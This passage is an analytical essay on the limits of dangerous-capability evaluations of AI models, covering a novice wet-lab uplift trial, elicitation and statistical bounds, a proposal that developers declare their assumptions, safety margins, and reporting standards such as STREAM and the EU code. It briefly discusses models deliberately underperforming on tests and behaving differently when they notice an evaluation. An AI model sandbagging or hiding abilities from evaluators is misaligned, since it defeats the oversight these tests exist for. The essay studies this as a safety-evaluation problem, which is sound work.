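Hong and colleagues tested the tasks and consulted experts beforehand, but they report that novices found the work much harder than they had expected from either source. They recommend larger pilots or longer trials in future. Earlier hands-on studies by other groups were of little help because they were short or had at most ten participants.

A pilot of the whole sequence would have needed quite a few people. With 30 novices and no AI, two or fewer would finish about 68% of the time if the true success rate were 6.6%, but only 6% of the time if it were 18.8%. A pilot of the DNA task alone would have given a warning more cheaply. With ten novices, two or fewer would succeed about 73% of the time if the true rate were 18%, but less than 2% of the time if it were the assumed 58.5%. Even this pilot would have taken several weeks, since participants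 in the trial had about six weeks for the task. The researchers would still have had to choose between recruiting more people, allowing more time and making the task easier, but they could have done so before spending the money.

Expert opinion was a poor substitute for a pilot study. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the trial's main result before anyone knew it. The median forecast was 12% without AI and 27% with it. The 17 virologists were furthest off, with medians of 30% and 40%. The 30 "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate predictions) came closest, with 8% and 16%. The groups were small, so their ranking is uncertain, but every group expected AI to help a good deal.

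Positive controls would have helped too. After the trial, but before they knew which participants had used AI, the researchers cut the standard for producing the virus to a fifth of its original level. They had given participants too little material to realistically meet the original standard, and they based the new one on what their own staff could achieve. If the staff had tried the task with the same amount of material before the trial, they would probably have found the problem.

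A later analysis, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found a weakness in one of the intermediate measures. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans worked with colleagues at SecureBio and RAND, two organisations that study biological risks, to review participants' notebooks and their conversations with AI. One step in the DNA task was to choose the right materials, which participants could do entirely on a computer. The trial's records showed that 56 of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials had asked for the right ones. But many had asked for a mix of right and wrong items and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 of the 60 had both the right materials and a suitable method in their last attempt, and 12 of those succeeded.

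The main result is unaffected because it depended on what participants produced, but the explanation changes. Twelve successes out of 56 would suggest that beginners lacked manual skill, while 12 out of 29 suggests that bad advice from the AI stopped many of them earlier. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes, so bad advice may already be a smaller obstacle. Comparing the records with a few notebooks during a pilot could have revealed the scoring problem. The researchers could also have tested the AI models on the computer step before recruiting anyone.

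### What failed attempts cannot show

A trial with human participants measures both the model's ability and people's skill in using it. In the novice trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture for the model to examine. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave beginners biology problems on a computer and found that those with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. But the AI models often did better alone than with a beginner's help, so the beginners were not making full use of them. However, Hong and colleagues found no clear sign that people who used the AI more, or uploaded more pictures, did better at growing cells.

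If the threat model is about untrained people, clumsy use of the AI is part of what the trial should measure. But real attackers may have much longer than eight weeks to learn, or may find someone who already knows how to use the model well.

When evaluators test a model alone, they do all of the elicitation. If the model fails all 30 independent attempts, the calculation used for the water company's 60 runs gives a 95% upper bound of about 9.5% on its success rate. This bound applies only to the model with the prompts, tools and budget the evaluators gave it.

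The upper bound on the attainable success rate is 9.5% divided by f, where f is the fraction of the attainable rate that the evaluators' elicitation reached. If f is a quarter, the bound is 38%, which is too high to conclude that the model is incapable. If the evaluators left out a tool that the task requires, f is zero and there is no bound.

Evaluators cannot determine f by making more attempts. After 300 failures, the bound for the tested setup drops to about 1%, but those same failures give a bound on the attainable rate of 4% if f is a quarter and 20% if f is one twentieth.

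Evaluators can learn something about f from similar tasks at which the model sometimes succeeds. If their usual setup achieves 10% on those tasks and a better one achieves 40%, then f, the fraction of the attainable rate that the usual setup reaches, is at most a quarter there. It could be lower, because a still better setup may exist. Elicitation experiments can therefore show that f is below 1 but never that it equals 1, so any negative conclusion depends partly on the assumption that elicitation was adequate.

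Such a gap can exist even when the score is high. Suppose a model scores 70% on a reasoning test with a standard setup and 100% with a setup adapted to that model. The standard setup then yielded 70% of the attainable score. If the same fraction applied to a bound of 9.5%, the corrected bound would be about 13.6%. The fraction could be quite different for hacking or biology, and nobody could work it out from the 70% score alone.

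The standard setup can still be appropriate. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science points out that evaluators may need to treat all models alike to compare them, but should use whatever works best for a particular model to find out what it can do. A developer that wants to rule out a dangerous capability needs the second approach, even if it publishes scores from the first.

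### Where the comparison with laboratories breaks down

A bacterium in next month's water samples will be much like the one in the positive control, but AI models change faster. Four new leading models came out during the eight weeks of the novice trial, according to METR (2026), an evaluation group with a researcher who helped run the trial. Participants got access to some of these models partway through, so the trial did not test a single fixed product. Even an unchanged model can become more useful after release, as other companies build tools around it.

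Some pre-studies remain valid when the model changes. A human baseline still holds as long as the task stays the same, and so does the finding that a simulated network can be broken into. Evaluators may have to recheck a grader if a new model writes in a different style. They should repeat elicitation experiments for every model, because a prompt that suits one may work badly for the next.

Most laboratory trials look for an effect, while a developer usually wants to show that there is little or none. Failing to find a significant effect does not show this. Medical researchers who want to show that a new treatment is no worse than an old one first decide how much worse would be acceptable, then require the whole confidence interval to stay within that margin. Hong and colleagues tested whether AI helps, so they had no such margin. Their interval ends at 6.9 percentage points, so their result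 would pass if the largest acceptable increase in the completion rate were 10 points, but fail if it were 5. Somebody has to choose the limit before seeing the interval, for the reason Gekker and colleagues give for fixing thresholds early.

The forecasting study came close to doing this for public risk. Parry and colleagues asked forecasters how possible results from a repeat of the trial with newer models would change their risk estimates. If 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without, the median estimate of the chance of a very damaging human-caused outbreak in 2028 would rise from 0.3% to 0.7%. These figures are opinions, but if someone repeats the trial, readers will be able to see how forecasters judged such a result in advance.

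Negative claims also change the tester's incentives. A drug company that runs a sloppy trial may fail to detect its drug's benefit, so it has a reason to prepare well, but a developer that tests its own model with weak elicitation and few attempts gets the reassuring answer it wanted. Preregistration offers limited protection because a developer can register a weak test and then run it as planned.

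The novice trial also involved outside interests. Its funders included the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by AI companies, and staff from several of those companies helped design the trial. The funders did not control the design, though, and blinding and random assignment left less room for anyone to influence the result. Similar protections for a developer's own evaluation would include outside checks on the elicitation and a positive control that the developer did not choose.

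Unlike a water sample, an AI model may notice that someone is testing it. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that models can behave differently when something in the prompt suggests an evaluation, and advises evaluators to report any remarks that show the model has noticed. A model that makes no such remarks may still have noticed, and researchers do not yet have a good way to measure awareness that a model does not express.

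Positive controls are little help with this problem. A model that recognised a dangerous test and held back could still do well on a harmless control task, so the control would pass even though the negative result was wrong. Evaluators can rewrite the task to look more like ordinary use and see whether the score changes, but an unchanged score could mean that the model recognised both versions. Evaluators can state clearly that they don't know whether the model held back, but no pre-study can currently settle the question.

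Time is another constraint. According to METR, developers typically have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release. The novice trial took four people more than a year to organise and run, and cost $1.9 million. METR considers skilled staff a bigger obstacle than money, since a leading set of biology test questions cost more than the trial. Before the new model exists, developers can check graders, collect human baselines and try out the tools on an older model. The elicitation experiments have to wait for the new model, so they fall in the busiest weeks.

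METR proposes running large trials about twice a year, in addition to the quick tests that developers can run on every model. The trials would show how well scores on the quick tests predict what people can do in a real laboratory. In effect, they would be pre-studies for the next several releases. But a prediction based on one generation of models may fail for the next, particularly if the newer models stop making the mistakes that held people back.

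Scientists can publish an inconclusive result and leave the question to a later study, as Hong and colleagues did with the smaller effects. A developer cannot postpone its decision in the same way, because withholding a model is also a decision, with drawbacks for the company and for people who would have benefited from the model. METR suggests that a few months of higher risk may be tolerable while a trial is under way, if misuse is unlikely and the developer can strengthen its safeguards afterwards. The developer should have those safeguards ready before the result arrives, because building them can take months. This approach does not work for a model that anyone can download, because the developer cannot recall the copies if the trial turns out badly.

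## The proposal that developers declare and justify their assumptions

No developer has time to run a pre-study for everything, so any claim that a model is safe rests on some assumptions. In November 2024, Barnett and Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposed that regulators require developers to state and justify these assumptions, and that development halt if the justification is inadequate. Their proposal is the closest forerunner of a requirement to specify ignorance, although developers would declare what they assume rather than what they don't know, which is what Merton called for.

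### Assumptions about a model that exists

Barnett and Thiergart list three assumptions about existing models, all of which appeared in the water company example: that the threat modelling is complete, the proxy tasks are valid and the elicitation is adequate. Whether a developer can justify these assumptions depends on which of two kinds of harm the paper distinguishes is at issue, misuse by people or harm that an AI system causes by acting on its own, against its developer's wishes.

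In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) suggest that a developer might be able to justify all three assumptions for misuse, because the evaluators only have to match human attackers. Evaluators can also give themselves advantages, such as a version of the model without safety training and permission to fine-tune it, while the public gets only monitored access. A thief who copied the model would have the same advantages, so Barnett and Thiergart argue that such a safety case also depends on the developer's computer security. They doubt that evaluators could match a hostile state, and they thought it extremely likely that evaluations at the time were missing important threats or capabilities.

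There is no human standard to meet for autonomous systems. A model might notice routes to harm that no person would, or succeed at a dangerous task without the skills that the proxy task measures. It might also deliberately do badly in a test. Evaluators would have to get close to the true limit of the model's abilities, and Barnett and Thiergart do not see how anyone could show that they had. Fine-tuning on examples of good performance may overcome deliberate underperformance, but nobody can supply examples of an attack that no human has discovered.

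### Assumptions about the next model

Developers also use evaluations to decide whether it is safe to train a more capable model. They cannot test a model that does not exist yet, so they look for precursor capabilities, which are lesser abilities they expect to appear before dangerous ones. If the current model lacks the precursors, they go ahead. Barnett and Thiergart find seven assumptions in this reasoning.

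| Assumption | Can a developer justify it? |
|---|---|
| Evaluators have considered every threat relevant to the next model | Perhaps one day for misuse; not feasible for autonomous systems |
| The proxy tasks measure the precursors well | As for existing models |
| The dangerous ability cannot appear without the precursors | Not rigorously at present |
| Evaluators have drawn out the precursors fully | As for existing models |
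| The gap between precursor and danger is large enough to give a warning | No |
| Evaluators are tracking everything that makes models more capable | Perhaps, if developers report honestly |
| Forecasts based on the tests are accurate | Not yet, because nobody has a track record |

To illustrate the assumption about the gap, suppose a developer tests its model each time the computing power used in training doubles, and the dangerous ability appears at 1.5 times the computing power that produces the precursor. If the precursor appears just after one test, the developer will find both abilities at the next. The developer can be sure of a warning only if the gap is at least as large as the step between tests. If the precursor is equally likely to appear at any point between tests (on a logarithmic scale), the chance of a warning is ln 1.5 / ln 2, or a little under 60%. Testing at every 1.5-fold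 increase would guarantee a warning, but the developer does not know that the figure is 1.5. There may be no gap if some third factor produces both abilities together.

### The halting rule

Under the proposed rule, developers would publish their assumptions with a justification for each, leaving out anything that might alert attackers to a new kind of threat. Outside experts would then assess the justifications. Development and certain deployments would stop if the evaluations showed a high enough probability of danger, or if developers had not listed their assumptions or justified them adequately. Developers could still run evaluations and learn from them, but they could not draw conclusions from the results about the model beyond the specific tests.

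For high-risk systems, reviewers would have to judge that the assumptions hold with "very high probability". The paper gives no figure, and the standard is harder to meet than it sounds because it applies to the whole list. If the assumptions are independent and reviewers are 95% sure of each, they can be only 86% sure that all three assumptions about existing models hold, and only 60% sure that all ten do. To be 95% sure of all ten, they would need to be about 99.5% sure of each. They could be less sure of each if the assumptions tend to hold or fail together, which is plausible when one team does all the work.

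### Turning assumptions into questions

Rewriting two of the ten assumptions as open questions shows how an assumption differs from specified ignorance.

A developer could restate the assumption "Our proxy task is valid" as the question "Does any model that fails to break into our simulated network succeed when the network has employees to deceive?" To find out, the water company's evaluators could run a dozen older models of varying ability on both kinds of network, with volunteers playing the employees. If even one model failed on the plain network and succeeded on the other, the assumption would be false. If no model did this, the developer would have some support for its proxy task, at least for models similar to those in the study.

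The assumption that "the gap is large enough" could become the question "In our last training run, how much more computing power did the model need to go from passing the precursor task to passing the dangerous one?" Developers save copies of a model during training, so they could answer this by testing those copies on both tasks. If even the finished model fails the dangerous task, the tests give only a minimum for the gap. The result may also not apply to the next model, particularly if the developer has changed its training methods.

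A developer could offer either study as its justification under Barnett and Thiergart's rule, and the two approaches would then be equivalent. They differ when nobody has done the study. Under the rule, the developer can still defend the assumption with an argument, and reviewers have to decide whether the argument is good enough. If the developer states the question instead, it can agree with reviewers beforehand which results would support the conclusion, and they draw the conclusion only once the results are in.

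The assumption of complete threat modelling is much harder to rewrite, because no study can show that every route to harm has been found. Evaluators could estimate how many routes are missing with a method that biologists use to count animals. Suppose one team lists 20 routes and another, working separately, lists 15, with 10 routes on both lists. The estimated total is 20 × 15 / 10 = 30. The two lists together contain 25, so about five are missing. But if both teams had the same training, their lists will overlap too much and the estimate will be too low. The method also doesn't identify the missing routes.

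### Would the rule stop all frontier development?

Barnett and Thiergart themselves say that nobody can currently justify several of the ten assumptions. Read literally, the rule would therefore stop nearly everyone developing the most capable models, however careful their tests. People who think such models could well cause a catastrophe may see this as the right result, while those who think the danger is small will see it as a ban presented as a disclosure requirement.

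The strict standard applies only to high-risk systems, but whoever decides which systems are high-risk relies on the same assumptions if they decide by testing capabilities.

The rule also gives developers little incentive to answer the questions they can. A developer that has justified eight assumptions out of ten must stop, just like one that has justified none. Reviewers would be under pressure to accept poor justifications, because rejecting one could shut down a large company's main project. Barnett and Thiergart warn that when a model fails an evaluation, there will similarly be strong economic and political incentives to find quick, incomplete fixes, or to argue that the science of evaluation is too young to justify a halt.

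British nuclear regulation allows a project to go ahead with an unresolved issue if there is a plan to resolve it. Barnett and Thiergart's rule has no such provision. Adding one would make the rule easier to comply with and would reward developers for starting the studies, but it would also let them leave the same question unresolved from one model to the next.

### Lower bounds and safety margins

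Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, accept that a test may seriously underestimate a model. So that developers can keep using evaluations without halting, they recommend treating scores as lower bounds and keeping a conservative safety margin. A developer worried about a 10% success rate might, for example, add safeguards at 2%. They concede that their approach is designed for misuse and does not address misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend.

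Barnett and Thiergart also want cautious limits, but the two sides disagree about how much a margin can achieve. Barnett and Thiergart write that protections must go further than the abilities a model has shown, but "we cannot be certain how far beyond".

In one of their examples, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the software flaws of one common type in a set of hacking tests called CyberSecEval 2. Researchers at Google then gave the same model better supporting software, in a project called Naptime, and it exploited 71% in a single attempt and 100% when it could try several times. Even the single-attempt figure is a 14-fold increase, and nobody knew the size of that increase before Naptime. If the water company's evaluators had to allow for an increase that large, their upper bound of almost 5% after 60 failures would become almost 70%. They would need about 425 failures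 in a row to rule out a 10% success rate.

Modest margins can also change a decision. As an illustration, Bowen and colleagues tested four models from 2024 on about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions related to dangerous knowledge. They set a limit of 60% correct answers, with no margin. They suggested that Claude 3.5 Sonnet (55%) and Gemini 1.5 Pro (45%), which stayed below the limit, might be safe even if anyone could download them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have failed with a margin of ten percentage points, and both would have failed with a margin of twenty.

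A developer could base its margin on past cases in which better elicitation raised an older model's score, and make it large enough to have covered, say, nine in ten of them. This works only if future gains resemble past ones. The record is also incomplete, because it contains only tasks that someone retested with better methods.

For misuse, the developer needs to know only how much more an attacker could get out of the model than the developer's own evaluators did, not the model's full potential. It can estimate this by giving a skilled outside team the time and money an attacker might have. No outside team can imitate a model acting on its own, so a margin for that risk is largely guesswork.

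A safety margin is therefore also an assumption about the size of the gap, and it belongs on the list with the others. It has the advantage of being a number, so if it is too small, an outside team can show this.

### What developers' frameworks state

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) shows how little of this developers had put in writing. In December 2025, Stelling, Murray and their colleagues at SaferAI, a non-profit organisation, assessed the safety frameworks of twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria. Each criterion is scored from 0% to 100%. A framework scores 0% if it does not mention the criterion, 10% if it barely acknowledges it, 25% if it gives limited information and 50% if it has a structured approach with important gaps. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

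None of the criteria matches Barnett and Thiergart's list exactly, but several come close.

| What the framework should contain | Highest score | Companies at 10% or below |
|---|---|---|
| A process for finding unknown risks before release | 10% (Amazon) | 12 |
| Reasons for leaving out known risks | 50% (OpenAI) | 9 |
| Reasons to think that elicitation matches what attackers could do | 90% (OpenAI) | 5 |
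| How the company allows for later improvements to a finished model | 50% (Anthropic, Microsoft) | 7 |
| The assumptions behind safeguards against loss of control | 50% (Google DeepMind) | 10 |
| A policy of halting if safeguards fall short | 50% (Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, xAI) | 3 |

The criterion on stated assumptions covers safeguards rather than evaluations. Developers meet it by stating their assumptions, such as that the model is not hiding its abilities, and testing whether they hold. Google DeepMind scored 50% because it acknowledged that such safeguards rest on assumptions but did not say which assumptions each safeguard needs. Meta scored 25%. No criterion directly assesses whether the proxy tasks are valid.

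Companies did best on elicitation, but they said much less about what it might have missed. Under the criterion on later improvements, companies earn credit for stating the size of their safety margin and justifying it from past progress. Stelling and colleagues gave Anthropic 50% for taking widely available improvements into account, and Microsoft 50% for promising to retest at least every six months. Both practices are sensible, but neither sets the size of a margin.

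Two companies' treatment of unknown risks is particularly relevant to specified ignorance. In an early version of its framework, OpenAI admitted that its list of risk categories was "almost certainly not exhaustive" and set up a team effort to find new ones. SaferAI gave a later version 0% for finding unknown risks before release. Cohere left out the risk of AI systems acting autonomously or copying themselves, partly because research on how likely this is was still immature. Merton would have treated that gap in knowledge as something to investigate, not as a reason to set the risk aside.

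These scores measure what companies promise in writing. A company may do more or less than its framework requires, and a well-described process may still be bad. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, which came third.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) later used SaferAI's indicators in an assessment of evidence up to June 2026. Its independent reviewers gave Anthropic's framework a B−, OpenAI's a C+ and Google DeepMind's a C. They graded each framework as a whole, so the grades do not show whether any company has begun to list its assumptions.

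Companies have moved away from Barnett and Thiergart's proposal on halting. Anthropic's original policy, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, committed it to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Version 2.2, which SaferAI scored, still contained a commitment to pause, but in February 2026 Anthropic replaced it with a version that dropped the promise to pause unilaterally, and explained its reasons at length. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or abandoned their pledges, and some of the four companies cited what their competitors do. Barnett and Thiergart's rule is stricter than the pledge Anthropic gave up, because it would also halt a developer that had no good reason to trust its own tests. Developers are therefore unlikely to adopt it unless a law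 requires them to.

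## What reporting standards ask evaluators to disclose

Under Barnett and Thiergart's rule, a developer that could not justify its assumptions would have to stop. Existing reporting standards only set out what developers should disclose about their tests, leaving readers to judge whether the tests support the conclusion.

### How STREAM works

Developers usually publish a model report, or system card, with each major new model to describe how they tested it. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, published in August 2025, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues complained that these reports often look like scientific papers but leave out basic details of method. They proposed a standard for reporting the results of chemical and biological benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a method of scoring. One precedent was CONSORT, the guidelines for reporting clinical trials. They also cite Merton for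 his view that science advances when other people can scrutinise and build on its findings, but not for his work on specified ignorance.

The three lead authors each wrote a draft, starting from a checklist that a colleague had already used on model reports, then combined the drafts. Twenty-three experts from governments, civil society, universities and AI companies commented on the combined draft. Five people then used a nearly final version to score two recent model reports, and the team clarified the wording in response to their feedback.

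The finished standard has 28 criteria in six groups.

| Group | Criteria | Examples of what a report should contain |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The threat model, scores that would rule a capability in or out, a sample question |
| Test construction, grading and scoring | 9 | The number of questions, who wrote the answers, how far graders agreed |
| Elicitation | 3 | The version of the model, active safeguards, prompts and tools |
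| Model performance | 3 | Average and best scores, confidence intervals, results under other conditions |
| Baselines | 5 | How human experts scored, or why nobody tested them |
| Interpretation of results | 5 | The conclusion, what would have changed it, time for review before release, disagreements |

Some criteria are alternatives. A test with human graders, for example, does not have to meet the three criteria on automated grading.

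Each criterion has minimum requirements and further requirements for full credit. For statistical uncertainty, the minimum is a confidence interval or similar measure, and full credit also requires the number of runs and a clear presentation of the figures. A report scores half a point for meeting the whole minimum, one point if it also meets all or most of the further requirements, and nothing if it misses any part of the minimum. McCaslin and colleagues consider a report detailed enough for independent scrutiny only if it fully satisfies all the criteria. They kept the half points to reward developers who make an honest but incomplete effort.

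Only information in the report counts. The developer must include human experts' scores on a benchmark even if the benchmark's designers have already published them. The developer may withhold dangerous details if it shows them to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and that body vouches for them in the report.

STREAM measures only the quality of reporting. McCaslin and colleagues point out that a report can comply even if its evaluations are "highly flawed", as long as readers can see the flaws. The first version also leaves out human uplift studies, apart from some preliminary advice. Researchers who had run such studies told the team that a pilot can expose design problems early, which fits what happened in the novice trial.

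### Three model reports from spring 2025

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied STREAM, a reporting standard all three had helped write, to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The reports came out between April and June 2025, before STREAM existed. The researchers chose them because they were among the most detailed at the time. Some other companies had published no report at all for their leading models.

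Two analysts separately graded most of the benchmarks, noting the passages that supported each judgement. Only one analyst did this for Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three researchers then discussed the grades, settled the few remaining disagreements by majority vote and sent the results to the companies' safety teams for comment.

They counted 23 criteria, presumably because they treated alternatives as one. Sixteen were each met at least partly by at least one report, including eight that were met in full. No report met the other seven even partly. Individual benchmarks met fewer criteria, because these totals combine the best practice of all three companies. OpenAI met 11 of 20 applicable criteria at least partly for one laboratory-protocol test, but only 8 of 22 for a set of long-form questions on biological risk. Anthropic's best result was 11 of 23 and Google DeepMind's was 5 of 19.

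The companies also left out different information. All three used a version of the Virology Capabilities Test, in which the model has to work out what went wrong in a laboratory experiment.

| Information | o3 | Claude 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled confidence intervals on the virology test | No | No | Yes |
| Human experts' scores on the virology test | Yes | Yes | No |
| A sample question from any benchmark | No | No | No |
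| Full details of elicitation | No | No | No |
| Specific results that would have changed the conclusion | No | No | No |

The first two gaps are easy to fill, since each company could copy what another already does. The last three may have practical causes. A sample question could reveal dangerous information, and details of elicitation could help attackers or competitors. Reed and colleagues suggest blacking out the sensitive parts or letting an outside body check them.

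The last row matters most for specified ignorance, because a developer that says what would change its mind has to think about what its conclusion depends on. OpenAI had set indicative thresholds internally, while Anthropic published a threshold for individual benchmarks but did not explain how it would combine several results into a verdict. Reed and colleagues accept that developers may have good reasons to weigh the evidence as a whole. They ask only that developers publish an indicative set of results in advance, and developers could revise it later.

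The o3 report also shows how a developer can disclose its method without disclosing whether the test can still detect an improvement, which readers also need to know. OpenAI stated that it had used a multiple-choice version of the virology test with one correct answer per question. On this version, o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%, which looks like no progress. SecureBio, which designed the test, later recommended a harder version in which the model must pick out every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, so the easier version may have been unable to tell the two models apart.

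These results cover three reports from one spring, all for models that have since been surpassed. Reed and colleagues had the impression that model reports were becoming more detailed, and they concede that others could reasonably disagree with some of their grades.

### The Canadian guidance

The Canadian AI Safety Institute gives more general advice in ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?* (ISED is Canada's industry ministry). The advice applies to all kinds of evaluators, including companies, governments and independent researchers. At a minimum, they should disclose:

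- the purpose of the evaluation and the uses of the model to which it applies
- the method
- the model or system they tested, and its settings
- caveats and limitations, including statistical information on "uncertainty and unknowns in the measurement process"
- possible conflicts of interest

The fourth item uses the word "unknowns", but its explanation is mostly about measurement. It covers confidence intervals, tests that have become so easy that they no longer separate good models from better ones, and systematic errors by automated graders. In one example, a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 74% to 89%, so a rival's score of 87 is not good evidence that the rival is better. Under the guidance, evaluators should also help readers see where results may not generalise, but they need not state which unknowns the conclusion depends on.

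The fifth item covers conflicts of interest. STREAM has no criterion for these, though it does cover the affiliations of the people who wrote and graded a test. Readers of a developer's list of unknowns need to know who would benefit from a short list.

Both standards allow evaluators to withhold dangerous material. The Canadian guidance suggests different levels of detail for the public, for trusted bodies such as governments, and for the developer, which needs to know about weaknesses to fix them. A similar arrangement could work for unknowns, since attackers might also be interested to learn that nobody has tested a particular route of attack.

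### The European code's duties

European Union law requires some of this reporting. The AI Act imposes duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models, and a code of practice from July 2025 gives them one way to comply. Signing the code is voluntary, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). The signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta is not on the list. A company that does not sign must still show by other means that it complies with the Act.

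The safety chapter, which *AI Act Documents* reproduces, applies to the most advanced models. Developers must send the Commission's AI Office a model report that includes the following.

| Subject | What the developer must provide |
|---|---|
| Reasons for going ahead | "a detailed justification for why the systemic risks stemming from the model are acceptable", with its safety margins |
| When those reasons fail | "the reasonably foreseeable conditions" under which the justification "would no longer hold" |
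| Use of the model | "explanations of uncertainties and assumptions about how the model would be used" and built into AI systems |
| Safeguards | A description of the safety mitigations and "their limitations" |

Developers must explain their uncertainties and assumptions about how people will use the model, but this duty does not cover how well the evaluations worked. They account for doubts about the evaluations in the safety margin, which must "take into account potential limitations, changes, and uncertainties"; the chapter gives poor elicitation as one example. A developer could therefore allow for weak elicitation in its margin without stating what it does not know about the elicitation.

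Under the code, the report must also document the evaluations' results, scoring and elicitation, and include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test. STREAM requires only one sample question and answer.

The code also requires the developer to update the report after release if one of the listed conditions occurs or new findings seriously undermine the justification. Even if neither happens, the developer must normally update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months, unless the models' abilities and behaviour have not changed.

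The rules on serious incidents come closest to Merton's idea. A developer that does not yet have all the required information must record what is missing in its incident report, then add what it learns at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident. The chapter has no similar rule for what a developer does not know about its model before release.

The AI Office receives the full report, but the public may get only a summary with "high-level descriptions" of the results and safeguards. Developers do not have to include the uncertainties or the conditions under which their justification fails in that summary. If the AI Office considers a developer to be acting in good faith, the developer can release the model with an interim report and deliver the full one up to 15 business days later. The interim report must contain the justification and those conditions but can leave out the documentation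 of the evaluations, so the AI Office may not see that evidence until the full report arrives.

The Commission has been able to enforce the rules since 2 August 2026. Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine companies up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information three weeks after enforcement began, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. For models already on the market when the rules took effect in August 2025, enforcement starts in August 2027 (AICEP, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*).

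Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that these powers leave an important gap, because developers decide what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, but nobody requires them to disclose these choices as decisions. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make the choices visible without dictating them. The code partly meets her objection. Signatories must keep track of the "key decisions" in their risk assessments and supply them if the AI Office asks, but the Office has to know that a decision was made before it can ask about it.

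### Disclosing work and disclosing ignorance

Most of these requirements concern what evaluators did. A smaller number concern what they do not know.

| | What evaluators did | What they do not know |
|---|---|---|
| STREAM | Questions, grading, elicitation, scores, baselines, time for review | Statistical error, limits on threat relevance, results that would change the conclusion, likely improvements after release, notable uncertainties and disagreements |
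| Canadian guidance | Purpose, method, model settings, conflicts of interest | Statistical error, other measurement problems, where results may not generalise |
| EU code | Evaluation methods and results, samples, safeguards, how the developer reached its decision | Uncertainties about use, limitations of safeguards, conditions under which the justification fails |

On a generous count, seven of STREAM's 28 criteria concern something unknown, and only one of these covers unknowns in general. It requires a developer to state whether any "notable uncertainties or disagreements" arose that could plausibly have affected its conclusions. For full credit, the developer must also summarise them and explain how it dealt with them.

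The request to disclose major limitations on an evaluation's relevance to the threat is weaker. It applies only "where applicable", and only full credit requires it, so a report can earn half a point without it. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders often won't be able to tell when a developer has ignored such a requirement, so the omission may not affect the score.

### A compliant report with the main question missing

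McCaslin and colleagues wrote STREAM for biology and chemistry, but they expect it to be fairly easy to extend to hacking. The example of the invented water company shows whether a report could satisfy every item in STREAM and still omit the question its conclusion depends on.

Suppose the developer reports all 60 runs, the exact version of the model, its prompts, tools and computing budget, and the upper limit of almost 5% on the success rate. As a human baseline, a professional security tester broke into the same simulated network. The developer had registered in advance with a government institute that it would rule out the capability only if the upper limit was below 10%. Two successes would have pushed the limit just over 10% and changed the conclusion. The staff had two weeks to consider the results, and nobody disagreed. According to the report, any disagreement would have gone to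 the chief executive.

All of this could be true, and the report could earn full marks, even though nobody has asked whether the model could get in by deceiving employees, whom the simulated network lacks. If the developer never thought of this question, it had no limitation to report and no uncertainty to discuss. If the developer thought of it but judged it minor, the report could leave it out and outsiders would probably not notice.

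The criterion on what would have changed the conclusion comes closest to covering this, since it allows evidence from outside the evaluations. But a developer can satisfy it by naming other possible results of the tests it ran. McCaslin and colleagues' own model answer lists five findings that would have raised the risk level, such as a higher benchmark score or a larger effect in an uplift study, and all five come from work the imaginary developer had carried out.

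The European duty to list conditions has a different weakness. It covers conditions under which a justification "would no longer hold," which assumes that the justification holds now. A developer could properly list a serious incident or a new hacking tool. But if the model can already deceive employees, the justification never held. A careful developer could still write, "Our justification fails if someone shows that the model can get in by deceiving employees." That would come close to specified ignorance, but the code does not require anyone to test for this before release.

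Even when a developer states an open question, it can draw its conclusion without answering it. Another of STREAM's model answers treats a score below 60% on a multiple-choice laboratory test as strong evidence that a model lacks expert skill, because science undergraduates score 60%. It gives as its main uncertainty that about 30% of the questions concern techniques most attackers would not use. Suppose a model scores 55% overall but only guesses at those questions, getting 25% of them right. Its score on the relevant questions must then be (55 − 0.3 × 25) / 0.7, or about 68%. That could reverse the conclusion, depending on how the undergraduates did on the same questions. The developer could find out by scoring the two groups of questions separately, but STREAM gives full credit for just stating the uncertainty.

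STREAM's defenders can reply that it is meant to give outsiders enough detail to find the missing question themselves. A fraud investigator who reads that the simulated network has no employees may see the problem at once, even though the developer's software specialists missed it. This is a good reason to require disclosure of ordinary details. But it depends on the right person reading the report, which often happens only after the model is available.

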